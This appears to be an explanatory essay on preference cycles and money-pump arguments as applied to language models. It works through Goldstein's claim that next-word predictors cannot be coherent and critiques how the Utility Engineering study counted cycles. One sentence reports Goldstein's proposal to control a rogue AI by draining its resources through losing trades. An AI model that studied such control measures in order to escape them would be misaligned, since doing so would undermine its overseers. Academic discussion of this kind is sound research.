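# Preference Cycles and Exploitability in Language-Model Agents: The Empirical Tests

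## Preferences, cycles and money pumps

An agent has a preference cycle if it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose, usually treats such cycles as a defect, and the best-known reason is the money pump argument. In theory, a trader can offer such an agent a series of swaps, each of which the agent likes, that leave it with the option it started with and less money.

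Researchers test large language models for preference cycles by making a model choose between two options, repeating this over many pairs, and checking whether the choices fit a single ranking. The result matters to anyone who wants to let a model buy and sell on a user's behalf, and it bears on whether a model can be said to have values at all. If the choices fit a ranking, that ranking predicts the model's choices on untested pairs, but if they form a cycle, no ranking can match them all.

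A study of this kind may find a cycle in a model's answers, compute from those answers how much money a trader could extract, or offer the model a sequence of trades and count what it loses. Only the last of these measures an actual loss, though readers can easily mistake a cycle for one.

### Ranking a set of options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparative evaluation of the form "the agent prefers X to Y". An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it considers X better, and is indifferent if it considers them equally good. For a language model, "preference" need only mean a pattern in the model's choices.

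Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. People's preferences are fairly often incomplete. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, without thinking them equally bad. Most experiments on language models use a pairwise forced choice, a prompt that shows two options and requires the model to name one. This format hides incompleteness, because the model names an option whether or not it has a settled preference.

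An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives an example of how a thoughtful person might break this rule. A department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. Each preference looks sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle.

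A utility function gives every option a number, and preferred options get higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so giving three options the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describes the same preferences as giving them 100, 7 and 0. No utility function can represent Mr. S.'s preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

His case is an instance of a general fact. If an agent makes a strict choice between every pair of options in a finite set, those choices fit a utility function exactly when they contain no cycle. Mr. S. shows why a cycle rules out a utility function. Conversely, if there is no cycle, we can start from any option and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. We can never return to an earlier option, since that would close a cycle, and the set is finite, so we must stop at an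 option that nothing beats. We put that option at the top of a list, then repeat the process with the remaining options. Each option beats every option below it on the list, so any numbers that decrease from top to bottom are a utility function.

Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking options three at a time is also enough to detect cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it chooses C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it chooses A over C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to three options. Researchers therefore report a cycle rate, the share of sampled triples of options on which the choices form a cycle. They sample because the number of triples grows quickly. With 500 options, there are 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples.

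All of this depends on the choices being strict. The *Preferences* entry describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker may be indifferent between every cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. These preferences contain no strict cycle, but no numbers can represent them, since a chain of equal numbers would make the first cup equal to the last. A forced choice never records a tie, so in the model experiments this problem appears as unstable answers.

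### Three trades and three dollars

To see how a money pump works, suppose an agent holds A and, like Mr. S., prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. It will pay $1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. A trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Agent holds afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | $0 |
| C in exchange for A, plus $1 | C | $1 |
| B in exchange for C, plus $1 | B | $2 |
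| A in exchange for B, plus $1 | A | $3 |

The agent has A again and is $3 poorer, even though it preferred the result of each trade to what it had before. For example, it would rather have C and be $1 down than have A and have paid nothing. The trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds cost the agent $300.

An agent that ranks C above B and B above A may pay $1 to swap A for B and another $1 to swap B for C. It then turns down every swap on offer, so its spending is limited, unlike that of an agent with cyclic preferences.

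Davidson and his co-authors published the first version of this story, in which Mr. S. bribes the department head for one contract after another, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells it with a price of $20 a swap, so one round costs $60. In his more general statement, only the last swap costs anything. That is enough for a money pump, because the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

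The 1955 paper also contains an objection to cycles that involves no trading. On its account, a rational choice is one where the agent prefers no other option to the one chosen. Mr. S. can't make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have another.

### What has to be true of the agent

A money pump works only on an agent that meets several conditions, and a cycle in the agent's answers does not show that it meets any of them.

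A money pump works only if the fee is small enough. If Mr. S. prefers B to C by a margin worth 10 cents to him, he will refuse to pay $1, and the pump above fails at the second offer. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there is always some fee, perhaps a tiny one, that the agent would pay. If the margin is smaller than the smallest coin, the trader can ask for a small chance of a payment instead. This seems right for an idealised agent, but the size of the loss then depends on the size of the margins, which a choice between two options does not reveal. The fee must also stay small enough after earlier payments, because an agent down to its last few dollars may value each of them more than it did at the start.

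A money pump works only if the agent is willing to trade. An agent that picks C when asked "A or C?" might still refuse to hand over A plus a dollar to get C, perhaps because it favours whatever it already holds or distrusts a stranger who keeps making offers. The agent in the example also treats each offer as if it were the only one it would ever get, which decision theorists call myopic choice.

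Choices reveal circular preferences only if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Davidson and colleagues noted that choices happen at different times, so each of Mr. S.'s three choices might come from a momentary ranking that is consistent. They therefore treated a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, and particular choices as evidence for it. On that view, if Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C along the way, one would have to reconsider the verdict that he is irrational. Similarly, an agent whose tastes change can pay for a swap, pay again to undo it, and lose money without ever holding circular preferences.

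Finally, the agent must not see where the offers lead and refuse them, either before the first round or after it. It is disputed whether an agent that looks ahead escapes every version of the pump or only the simple one.

Gustafsson argues that for a loss to count against the agent's preferences, the trader must also not rely on any knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks. Otherwise, even a perfectly rational agent could lose money, as a buyer does when the seller hides a fault in a car. From here on, "exploitable" means open to a guaranteed loss, through offers the agent accepts, from someone who knows no more than the agent does.

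A money pump exploits an agent's preferences through a sequence of trades that leaves it with what it started with, minus some money. A Dutch book exploits an agent's probabilities through a set of bets that are each fair given those probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent that assigns a 51% chance to a statement and a 51% chance to its negation.

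### When the answers are samples

Mr. S. has one answer to each question, but a language model can generally give different answers to the same question, because it produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a typical kind of prompt, which describes two states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and instructs the model to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each prompt ten times, and they showed each pair in both orders. They recorded the result as a probability, the share of answers in which the model chose one option over the other.

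They ran these prompts at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's answer. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a 51 to 49 split would look the same as a 100 to 0 split.

Once a preference is a probability, a cycle can turn up by luck. Take three options x, y and z, and write p(xy) for the chance that the model picks x over y, so that p(yx) is 1 minus p(xy). Draw one answer for each pair, each independently of the others. There are two ways to get a circle, one in each direction, and the chance of a cycle is the sum of the two:

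p(xy) × p(yz) × p(zx) + p(yx) × p(zy) × p(xz)

A model with no preferences, choosing at random from each pair, produces a cycle in a given triple of options with probability 1/8 + 1/8, or 25%. This is the baseline for any reported cycle rate, so a rate of 20% is only slightly better than chance.

Suppose a model ranks x over y over z and follows that ranking 90% of the time on every pair. Choosing x over y, y over z and z over x requires following the ranking twice and breaking it once, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The opposite cycle requires breaking it twice and following it once, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The model therefore produces a cycle 9% of the time, even though its underlying preferences contain none. In general, a model that follows its ranking with probability q on every pair produces cycles at a rate of q(1 − q). To get below 1%, it has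 to follow the ranking about 99% of the time.

The same formula covers a model whose preferences really are circular, and the comparison is instructive.

| How the model chooses | Chance of a cycle in one triple |
|---|---|
| Coin flip on every pair | 25% |
| One ranking, followed 60% of the time | 24% |
| One ranking, followed 90% of the time | 9% |
| One ranking, followed 99% of the time | 1% |
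| A circle, followed 60% of the time | 28% |
| A circle, followed 90% of the time | 73% |

The cycle rate separates a ranking from a circle very well when preferences are strong, but hardly at all when they are weak. In the weak case, the rates are 24% for a ranking and 28% for a circle, on either side of the 25% expected from random choice, and a modest sample of triples would not tell them apart. Asking each question repeatedly helps. If the model follows its ranking 90% of the time, ten answers on a pair will fail to show a majority for the higher-ranked option less than once in 500 cases, so counting majorities instead of single answers removes nearly all of the accidental cycles. Tests of stochastic transitivity, which put conditions on the choice probabilities themselves, build on the same idea.

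The cycle rate also depends on which options are tested, because real preferences are rarely equally firm on every pair. Suppose a model chooses at random between a kayak and a horse but always prefers either to an asteroid strike. Those three options can never form a cycle, because the asteroid strike loses both of its comparisons. A list of options that differ greatly in value will therefore yield a low cycle rate even from a model that is quite erratic about small differences, while a list of near-equals will push the same model's rate towards 25%.

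Noisy choices can still lose money for a model that trades. Consider again the model that follows x over y over z 90% of the time, now holding x, and assume (generously to the trader) that a $1 fee doesn't alter its choices. It will accept z in exchange for x 10% of the time, and then pay to trade z for y and y for x with a 90% chance at each step. In a single pass of three offers, it completes this losing round about 8% of the time. If the trader can repeat every refused offer, the model will eventually complete the round, after about 12 offers on average, compared with between three and four for a model that follows a true cycle 90% of the time. This calculation treats each answer as independent, but a model that can see its earlier refusals in the same conversation may well behave differently.

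## What theory predicts about language models

A trader can pump money out of a language model only if the model's preferences are cyclic and it accepts the trades. Philosophers disagree about whether generating text word by word forces a model to have cyclic preferences, and about whether an agent with such preferences must lose money.

### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that language models cannot avoid cyclic preferences, however large they grow. He starts from the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. The model outputs either the most likely word, which he calls greedy selection (equivalent to a temperature of zero), or a word drawn at random according to the probabilities. If a user asks the model whether it would rather do X or Y, the answer depends on which reply is more likely to follow the question.

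Goldstein makes two assumptions about these probabilities. The first is that they are semantically coherent, meaning that they fit the meaning of the questions. If a model has a 40% chance of answering "yes" to "Is A true?", it must have a 40% chance of answering "no" to "Is A not true?". He thinks an ideally rational model would meet this condition, but he mentions a known failure, the "reversal curse". A model trained on the sentence that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space could not say who the first woman in space was. GPT-4 made such errors much less often than GPT-3.

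He also assumes that the model is uncertain and spreads its probability over several answers. Human writers disagree, so a good predictor of their text has to assign probability to more than one continuation.

His betting example shows why this causes trouble. Events A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views of how likely each one is.

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
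|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, because its probability for "A or B" is the sum of its probabilities for A and B. We ask the model to name a price at which it would either buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if the event happens. With greedy selection it names $30 for A and $40 for B, because view 1 has the most weight. For "A or B" it names $30, because the probability is 30% in both views 2 and 3, which together have more weight than view 1. A trader can therefore sell the model the bets on A and B for $70 in total and buy the bet on "A or B" from it for $30. These trades form a Dutch book, because the model loses $40 whatever happens. If A or B happens, it wins $100 but owes the trader $100.

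A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views, putting A at 21%, B at 25% and "A or B" at 46%, the sum of the other two. Goldstein sees this as the difference between an agent and a next-word predictor. An agent works out each option's expected value, which is its average worth given everything that might be true, while a next-word predictor selects one reply by its probability. He adds that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities, but its expected value is a weighted average of the two values. He concludes that no amount of next-word prediction will reproduce a choice by expected value.

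The same problem arises with preferences. Goldstein imagines a model that spreads its probability over rankings of three actions (the circular model below). The ranked model beside it is a counterexample to his general claim.

| Ranking, best to worst | Circular model (Goldstein) | Ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 40% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 20% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 5% |
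| C, A, B | 20% | 5% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 10% |
| **Choice between A and B** | A, 60% | A, 65% |
| **Choice between B and C** | B, 60% | B, 65% |
| **Choice between A and C** | C, 60% | A, 80% |

With greedy selection, the circular model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If it would also pay a small price for each swap, a trader can keep taking its money by repeating the cycle. Voting theorists call this kind of cycle the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people with different rankings can produce a cyclic group preference, even though each person's ranking is consistent. In Goldstein's model, the rankings take the place of the voters.

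Goldstein concludes from this that more computing power should not remove the cycles, because a bigger next-word predictor will still be uncertain about the next word. He doubts that such a system could have beliefs and desires, since most theories of them require choices to be at least roughly coherent. He also suggests that people could control a rogue AI by offering it losing trades until it ran out of resources.

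### Uncertainty does not guarantee a cycle

The circular model behaves as Goldstein claims, but the ranked model is a counterexample to his broader claim that any next-word predictor will do so if it spreads its probability over enough rankings. The ranked model gives some probability to all six rankings, and no more to its most probable ranking than the circular model does. Its probabilities are just as coherent, yet with greedy selection it picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a consistent ranking.

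Under greedy selection, a model can choose A over B, B over C and C over A only if the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB have a combined probability above 50%. Each of these rankings agrees with two of the three choices, and each of the other three rankings agrees with one, so the probabilities of the three choices add up to 1 plus the combined probability of ABC, BCA and CAB. The cycle requires each choice to have a probability above 50%, so this sum must exceed 1.5. The three rankings have a combined probability of 80% in the circular model and exactly 50% in the ranked model. If we drew the six ranking probabilities at random, with every combination equally likely, only about one model in sixteen would have a cycle.

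If nothing tied a model's choices together, Goldstein could rightly reply that a real model faces thousands of options, so even a rare pattern should turn up among some three of them. But in a random utility model, each option has one underlying score, and the model's uncertainty is random noise of the same kind added to every score. The option with the higher score then wins more than half the time in every pair, so greedy selection never produces a cycle, no matter how many options there are. Such a model also meets both of Goldstein's assumptions, since each draw of the noise yields a ranking and the model's probability is spread over all the rankings that could result.

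Goldstein thinks the situation is worse when the model samples its answers, because it can then use one ranking for one question and a different one for the next. He claims that two rankings are enough to make it pumpable. This is too strong, because a model that splits its probability between ABC and ACB always chooses A over B and C, so it can't produce a cycle. Sampling from rankings that differ more will sometimes produce one. But as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues, variable choices don't by themselves show that a person or a model is irrational. Researchers have to decide how far the answers must favour one option before they attribute a preference. A cycle between majority answers is therefore much better evidence for Goldstein's view than a cycle between three single answers.

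### Likely words and good options

Choosing the best action and choosing the likeliest reply can be the same thing, though Goldstein contrasts them on the assumption that they differ. For example, the likeliest reply to "Would you rather have $10 or $5?" is "$10", and a model may give this reply because of what the options are. "Next-word predictor" describes the form of a model's output but not what determines the probabilities. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues similarly that anyone who insists that models only predict words could equally insist that they only crunch numbers.

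*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows how word probabilities could represent values. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. The paper treats these scores as utilities in a random utility model. If one option scores a point higher than another, it gets 73% of their combined probability, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Greedy selection always picks the option with the higher score, so if each option keeps its score from one question to the next, the choices will follow a single ranking.

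That "if" matters because the score has to belong to the option itself, not to the letter "A" beside it. The paper calls this condition label invariance. A model that favours whichever option comes first would fail it, and could produce cycles unrelated to the options. So Goldstein may be right that likely text drives some choices, but this needs to be tested.

There is some evidence that models do weigh options. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to take on contracts, and compared the decisions with the models' own estimates of their chances of success. The decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. The test was lenient, because it allowed any utility function that rises with wealth, but Goldstein's account gives no reason to expect models to pass even this test.

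Goldstein considers three responses to his argument. One is that a model might be consistent within a single conversation. His cases assume that the user asks each question separately, so the model can't see its earlier answers. If it can see that it chose A over B and B over C, it can choose A over C. He accepts this, and suggests that an agent might exist only for the length of a conversation. He recognises that this also weakens his proposal for controlling a rogue AI, since long conversations could let a model avoid the money pump.

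Another response is that the model might have coherent beliefs and desires internally, even if its answers are incoherent. Goldstein grants that a model could in principle develop such internal states and that they could shape its word probabilities, but he replies that its answers would still be incoherent. This reply seems to assume what he needs to prove. If the internal utilities led the model to choose the better option with 99% probability on every pair, its answers would almost always be coherent.

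The last response is that the probabilities might break one of Goldstein's assumptions. A model could derive its choice on A/C from its choices on A/B and B/C, or it could be nearly certain about every preference. Goldstein objects that either policy would make the model worse at predicting text, and that training penalises extreme predictions. This has some force for a model trained only to predict text, but developers usually train chat models further to give answers that people rate highly. Goldstein sets this extra training aside as irrelevant. It looks relevant here, because it rewards something other than accurate prediction.

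### An agent that sees the offers coming

Even if a model has cyclic preferences, one might object that it will refuse the money pump's trades if it knows the trader's plan. To test this objection, suppose the earlier agent, which holds A, prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, and pays $1 per swap, knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one (backward induction).

At the last offer, the agent would hold B and would pay to get A. It can therefore see that accepting the second offer would leave it with A and $3 poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and $1 poorer. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A for free and getting C for $1, and it takes C. So the agent buys C and then stops trading, although people often suppose it would refuse to trade at all.

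Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes a persistent trader who gets around this. There are still three rounds, but the trader repeats any refused offer in the next round. In the last round the agent will accept whatever swap is on offer, since no more will follow. In the second round, an agent that already holds C will end up with A if it accepts and B if it refuses, so it accepts. An agent that still holds A in the second round will end up with B if it accepts and C if it refuses, so it also accepts. In the first round, then, accepting leads to A at a cost of $3 and refusing leads to B at a cost of $2. The agent prefers A to B even at the extra dollar, so it accepts and pays $3 to end up with what it already had.

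This pump works only if the agent trusts that it would choose sensibly later even if it had just done something foolish, and it is hard to see why the agent should trust this. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids the problem. The agent starts with A and gets each new offer only if it has refused the one before.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to end the trading | A, minus $1 | It goes on to take B |
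| 2. Swap A for B | B | It goes on to take C |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. The agent would accept C at the third offer, so at the second it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between B and A minus $1, and it pays the dollar to end the trading, because it knows it would accept the swaps that came next.

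Read this way, the argument still assumes that the agent would choose sensibly after a foolish refusal. But accepting any offer ends the trading, so Gustafsson can reach the same result by assuming only that the agent trusts itself as long as it has done nothing foolish. Suppose it could refuse the first two offers without being foolish. It would then trust itself to take C at the third, which would make refusing B at the second foolish after all. So at least one of the two refusals must be foolish. If the first isn't, the second must be, and the agent would take B. But then refusing the first offer was foolish, because the agent prefers A minus $1 to B. In a further variant by Gustafsson, the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

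### Committing to a plan

An agent could escape all of these pumps by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that such an agent is either irrational in another way or no longer has cyclic preferences. If it sticks to the plan while preferring to break it, it acts against its own preferences. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it has escaped by dropping the ones that made it exploitable. If it keeps to the plan only because it hates being pumped, it is responding to a loss it can no longer undo, like someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

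Rabinowicz draws a milder conclusion. He thinks pumps work only on agents that make decisions one at a time, and that an agent choosing a whole sequence of actions at once would never choose the losing sequence. Cyclic preferences are then a risk for agents that can't plan all their actions together. He also discusses the view of Isaac Levi, who thinks cyclic preferences are irrational because they leave an agent unable to choose rationally among all three options at once. Levi denies that losing money to a pump shows this irrationality. If the agent can't control its later choices, refusing every offer was never an option, and the money it loses is more like a tax on its preferences.

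For a language model, we want to predict what it will do, not judge whether it ought to. A model that follows the rule "never pay to get back something I gave up" keeps its money, whether or not following the rule is rational. But it can only follow such a rule if it can see its earlier trades. A model that handles each offer in a fresh conversation has no plan to stick to unless the prompt includes one.

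### Theorems that do not mention losses

Writers on AI safety have often cited mathematical theorems to argue that advanced AI systems will become utility maximisers. The theorems don't establish the premise of this argument, that an agent must either act as if it maximises expected utility or risk ending up worse off than it needed to be. The best known, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four conditions, two of which are completeness and transitivity. It doesn't concern trades or losses. The theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey are of the same kind. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

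The link from preferences to losses therefore rests on money pumps, and some of their assumptions are doubtful for an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent can't compare a Fabergé egg with a lost wedding album, even if the egg were worth a dollar less. It might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never taking anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive, this rule never forces it to act against them. But if an agent with a strict cycle has traded A for B, the same rule would stop it from swapping B for A minus $1, even though it prefers A minus $1 to B.

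Forced-choice experiments hide missing preferences, so a cycle in a model's answers may come from arbitrary picks, in which case the model could avoid losing money through the cycle.

How much the agent knows about future offers is also in dispute. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. A trader lets it choose between A and C. If it picks C, the trader charges it a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, so it ends up with A but two pennies poorer than if it had picked A at the start. An agent that knew about the later offers would pick A. It would even pay a penny for A at the outset to avoid them, which looks odd but is better than losing two.

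We can fairly assume that an agent knows which offers it will receive when we are judging its rationality, since otherwise we could blame its loss on ignorance. The assumption is much less safe when we are predicting what an AI system will do, because a shopping assistant, for example, doesn't normally know what the next seller will propose. The assistant might well lose money to a trader with a hidden schedule of offers, but this wouldn't make it exploitable in the sense used here.

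### The smallest fee

A money pump works only if the agent will pay a fee to trade. For an agent whose preferences are too weak for it to pay even the smallest coin, Gustafsson proposed charging a small chance of paying that coin instead. A short essay titled *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that these chances also have a lower limit, because someone has to run the lottery, by flipping coins for example, and no physical process can produce arbitrarily small probabilities. An agent could therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by margins too small for any trader to charge for, and it would trade around the cycle for free without losing anything.

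One reply is that a one-in-a-billion chance of paying a dollar should, in practice, be small enough for the agent to accept. The essay's author answers that only the agent's own preferences determine what is small enough. This seems correct, but it helps the cyclic agent very little, since the author admits that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that doesn't care which option it gets. In practice, the loss depends on how much the agent will pay per trade. If it will pay only a hundredth of a cent, a trader who takes it round a three-option cycle a hundred times makes 300 trades and earns three cents.

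For a language model, adding a fee also changes the wording of the question. A model that picks C when asked "A or C?" may pick A when the prompt mentions a payment, however small.

### What experiments can check

Goldstein's circular model and the ranked model are hard to tell apart if researchers sample only one answer per pair, because the circular model then produces a cycle 28% of the time and the ranked model 18%. If researchers ask each question many times and take the majority answer, the circular model produces a cycle nearly every time and the ranked model almost never. Cycles that persist under repeated questioning would therefore support Goldstein. He also predicts that cycles persist in larger models, so if they become rarer as models grow, approaching zero, his claim about scale is wrong.

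Swapping the labels, reversing the order or rephrasing the question should change the answer if the words around the options drive the choice, and should make little difference if the content does. If Goldstein's point about conversations is right, a model that can see its earlier answers should produce fewer cycles than one that answers each question afresh.

The arguments about losses lead to sharper predictions. Suppose a model has a real preference cycle, and researchers tell it about every offer in advance. If it reasons backwards, it should make one trade in the simple pump and then stop, pay $3 to the persistent trader, and pay $1 at once in the upfront version. If it sticks to a plan of refusing all offers, it should lose nothing in any of the three. If it takes each offer as it comes, it should lose $3 in the simple pump. Raising the fee until the model refuses would show how strong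 its preferences are, and therefore how much a trader could take from it.

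## The study that found coherence rising with scale

Goldstein predicted that language models would keep producing preference cycles however large they grew. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported instead that more capable models answer more decisively, form fewer cycles and make choices that better fit a single utility function. They concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow, and much of the later research tests some part of that claim.

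### 500 outcomes and 8,965 pairs

The study uses 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are things the model receives, such as a horse or $10. Others are tasks, such as spending six hours helping an author edit a novel, or events in the world, such as a government shutdown or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Using the forced-choice prompt described earlier, the researchers collected 20 answers about each pair, ten with the options in each order. The model doesn't see its earlier answers, so it can't make new ones agree with them.

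The researchers tested 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and five proprietary ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2). The open models ranged from Qwen2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B. The appendix lists more than 18 open models, so it is unclear which ones were used for each result.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have taken about 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers instead asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7%, and used earlier answers to choose later questions. They began with 500 random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and estimated a utility for every outcome. They then repeatedly added up to 500 new pairs, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and estimated the utilities again. Comparing outcomes with similar utilities is more informative because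 a model's choice between very different outcomes is easy to predict. They tested the estimates on separate, randomly chosen pairs.

### A utility and a noise level for each outcome

To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the noise follows a bell curve. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a noise level σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

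P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. The wider the gap between the averages, and the smaller the noise, the more reliably the better option wins.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Outcome | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Kayak | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $10 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

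The gap between the horse and the kayak is 0.5 and the combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model picks the horse Φ(0.5) = 69% of the time. It picks the kayak over $10 in 84% of choices, and the horse over $10 in 96%. To fit these numbers to observed choices, a program adjusts a μ and a σ for each of the 500 outcomes, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

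Giving each outcome its own noise level lets the model fit preferences that a plain ranking fits badly. Suppose a language model has no clear preference between a car and $3,000, or between the car and $4,000, but always prefers $4,000 to $3,000. A large σ for the car and small ones for the sums of money fit all three comparisons.

A Thurstonian model's majority choices can't form a cycle. If a language model's majority answers form a cycle among three options, the fitted utilities must mispredict at least one of the three pairs. The share of held-out pairs that the utilities predict correctly is therefore a test of whether a single ranking describes the choices.

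### The trend across models

Mazeika and colleagues compared each result with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. They describe the trend as one of "scale", though exam scores also improve with better training data and methods. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The last column describes a simulated model that flips a coin for every answer.

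| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | GPT-4o | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness (average share of answers for the favoured option) | 0.87 | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Probability of a cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 | 2.5% | 33% |
| Held-out choices that the fitted utilities predict | 0.76 | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Gap between a lottery's utility and its expected utility | −0.87 | | |
| The same gap, with probabilities left unstated | −0.68 | | |
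| Free-form answers that match the highest utility | 0.87 | | |

The paper gives the cycle probabilities as logarithms, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for coin flips, and the table converts them into percentages. The coin-flip figure is as high as 58.7% because 20 fair flips split exactly 10–10 only 18% of the time, so one option usually comes out slightly ahead.

The best-known result is that the cycle probability falls below 1% for the largest models, although GPT-4o, also a strong model, is at 2.5%. Both figures are far below what coin flips would produce, and they are evidence against Goldstein's claim that cycles persist as models grow.

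### Fewer cycles without a better ranking

A falling cycle rate could mean that larger models rank the outcomes more coherently, or that they rank them no better than small models do but follow their ranking with less noise. To see how much noise alone can change the rate, we can keep the average utilities of the horse, the kayak and $10 fixed and multiply every noise level by the same factor. The last column gives the chance of a cycle in three single answers, calculated with the formula.

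| Noise level | Horse over kayak | Kayak over $10 | Horse over $10 | Average decisiveness | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 55% | 60% | 67% | 61% | 23% |
| 2 times | 60% | 69% | 81% | 70% | 18% |
| As above | 69% | 84% | 96% | 83% | 7% |
| 0.65 times | 78% | 94% | 99.7% | 90% | 2% |
| Half | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | 94% | 0.4% |

Every row has the same ranking, which contains no cycle, yet the cycle rate falls from 23% to 0.4% purely because the model becomes more decisive. At 90% decisiveness, about GPT-4o's level, the cycle rate is close to GPT-4o's 2.5%. Three invented utilities are a poor stand-in for 500 real ones, but the example shows that noise around a single ranking could produce numbers like these.

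Decisiveness alone doesn't show that a model has a ranking. A model that picked a winner for each pair at random and always kept to it would be perfectly decisive, yet 25% of its triples would form cycles, and no utility function would predict its held-out choices better than chance. GPT-4o's 92% held-out accuracy rules this out. So the study gives good evidence that the stronger models have something close to a ranking over these outcomes, but weaker evidence that their rankings are better ordered than those of small models.

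The accuracy of the fitted utilities doesn't settle the question, because noise lowers it too. Suppose a small model has a perfectly consistent ranking but picks the higher-ranked option only 60% of the time on each pair. With 20 answers per pair, the majority will favour the higher-ranked option in about 76% of pairs and tie in another 12%. Even the true ranking would predict only about 81% of the majority answers, counting half the ties as correct.

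A fairer test would compare the number of cycles in each model's preferences with the number expected from a single ranking with that model's level of noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes this kind of comparison and tests the Thurstonian fit's assumption of a single ranking.

### How to count a cycle

Mazeika and colleagues describe their cycle count in one sentence, saying that they sample triples at random and compute the probability of a cycle. They refer readers to Appendix C for details, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the February 2025 version and the study's limitations in the later conference version, and neither appendix explains the count.

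This matters because different methods give very different rates. In the row above where the noise is doubled, 18% of triples form a cycle if we take one answer per pair, but fewer than 1% do if we take the majority of 20 answers. Noise alone could explain GPT-4o's 2.5% if it came from single answers, but if it came from majorities, it would suggest some stable cycles or many near-ties. The coin-flip result doesn't help us decide which method was used, because either should give 25% and the reported figure works out at 33%. Perhaps the sample was small or the calculation differs in some other way.

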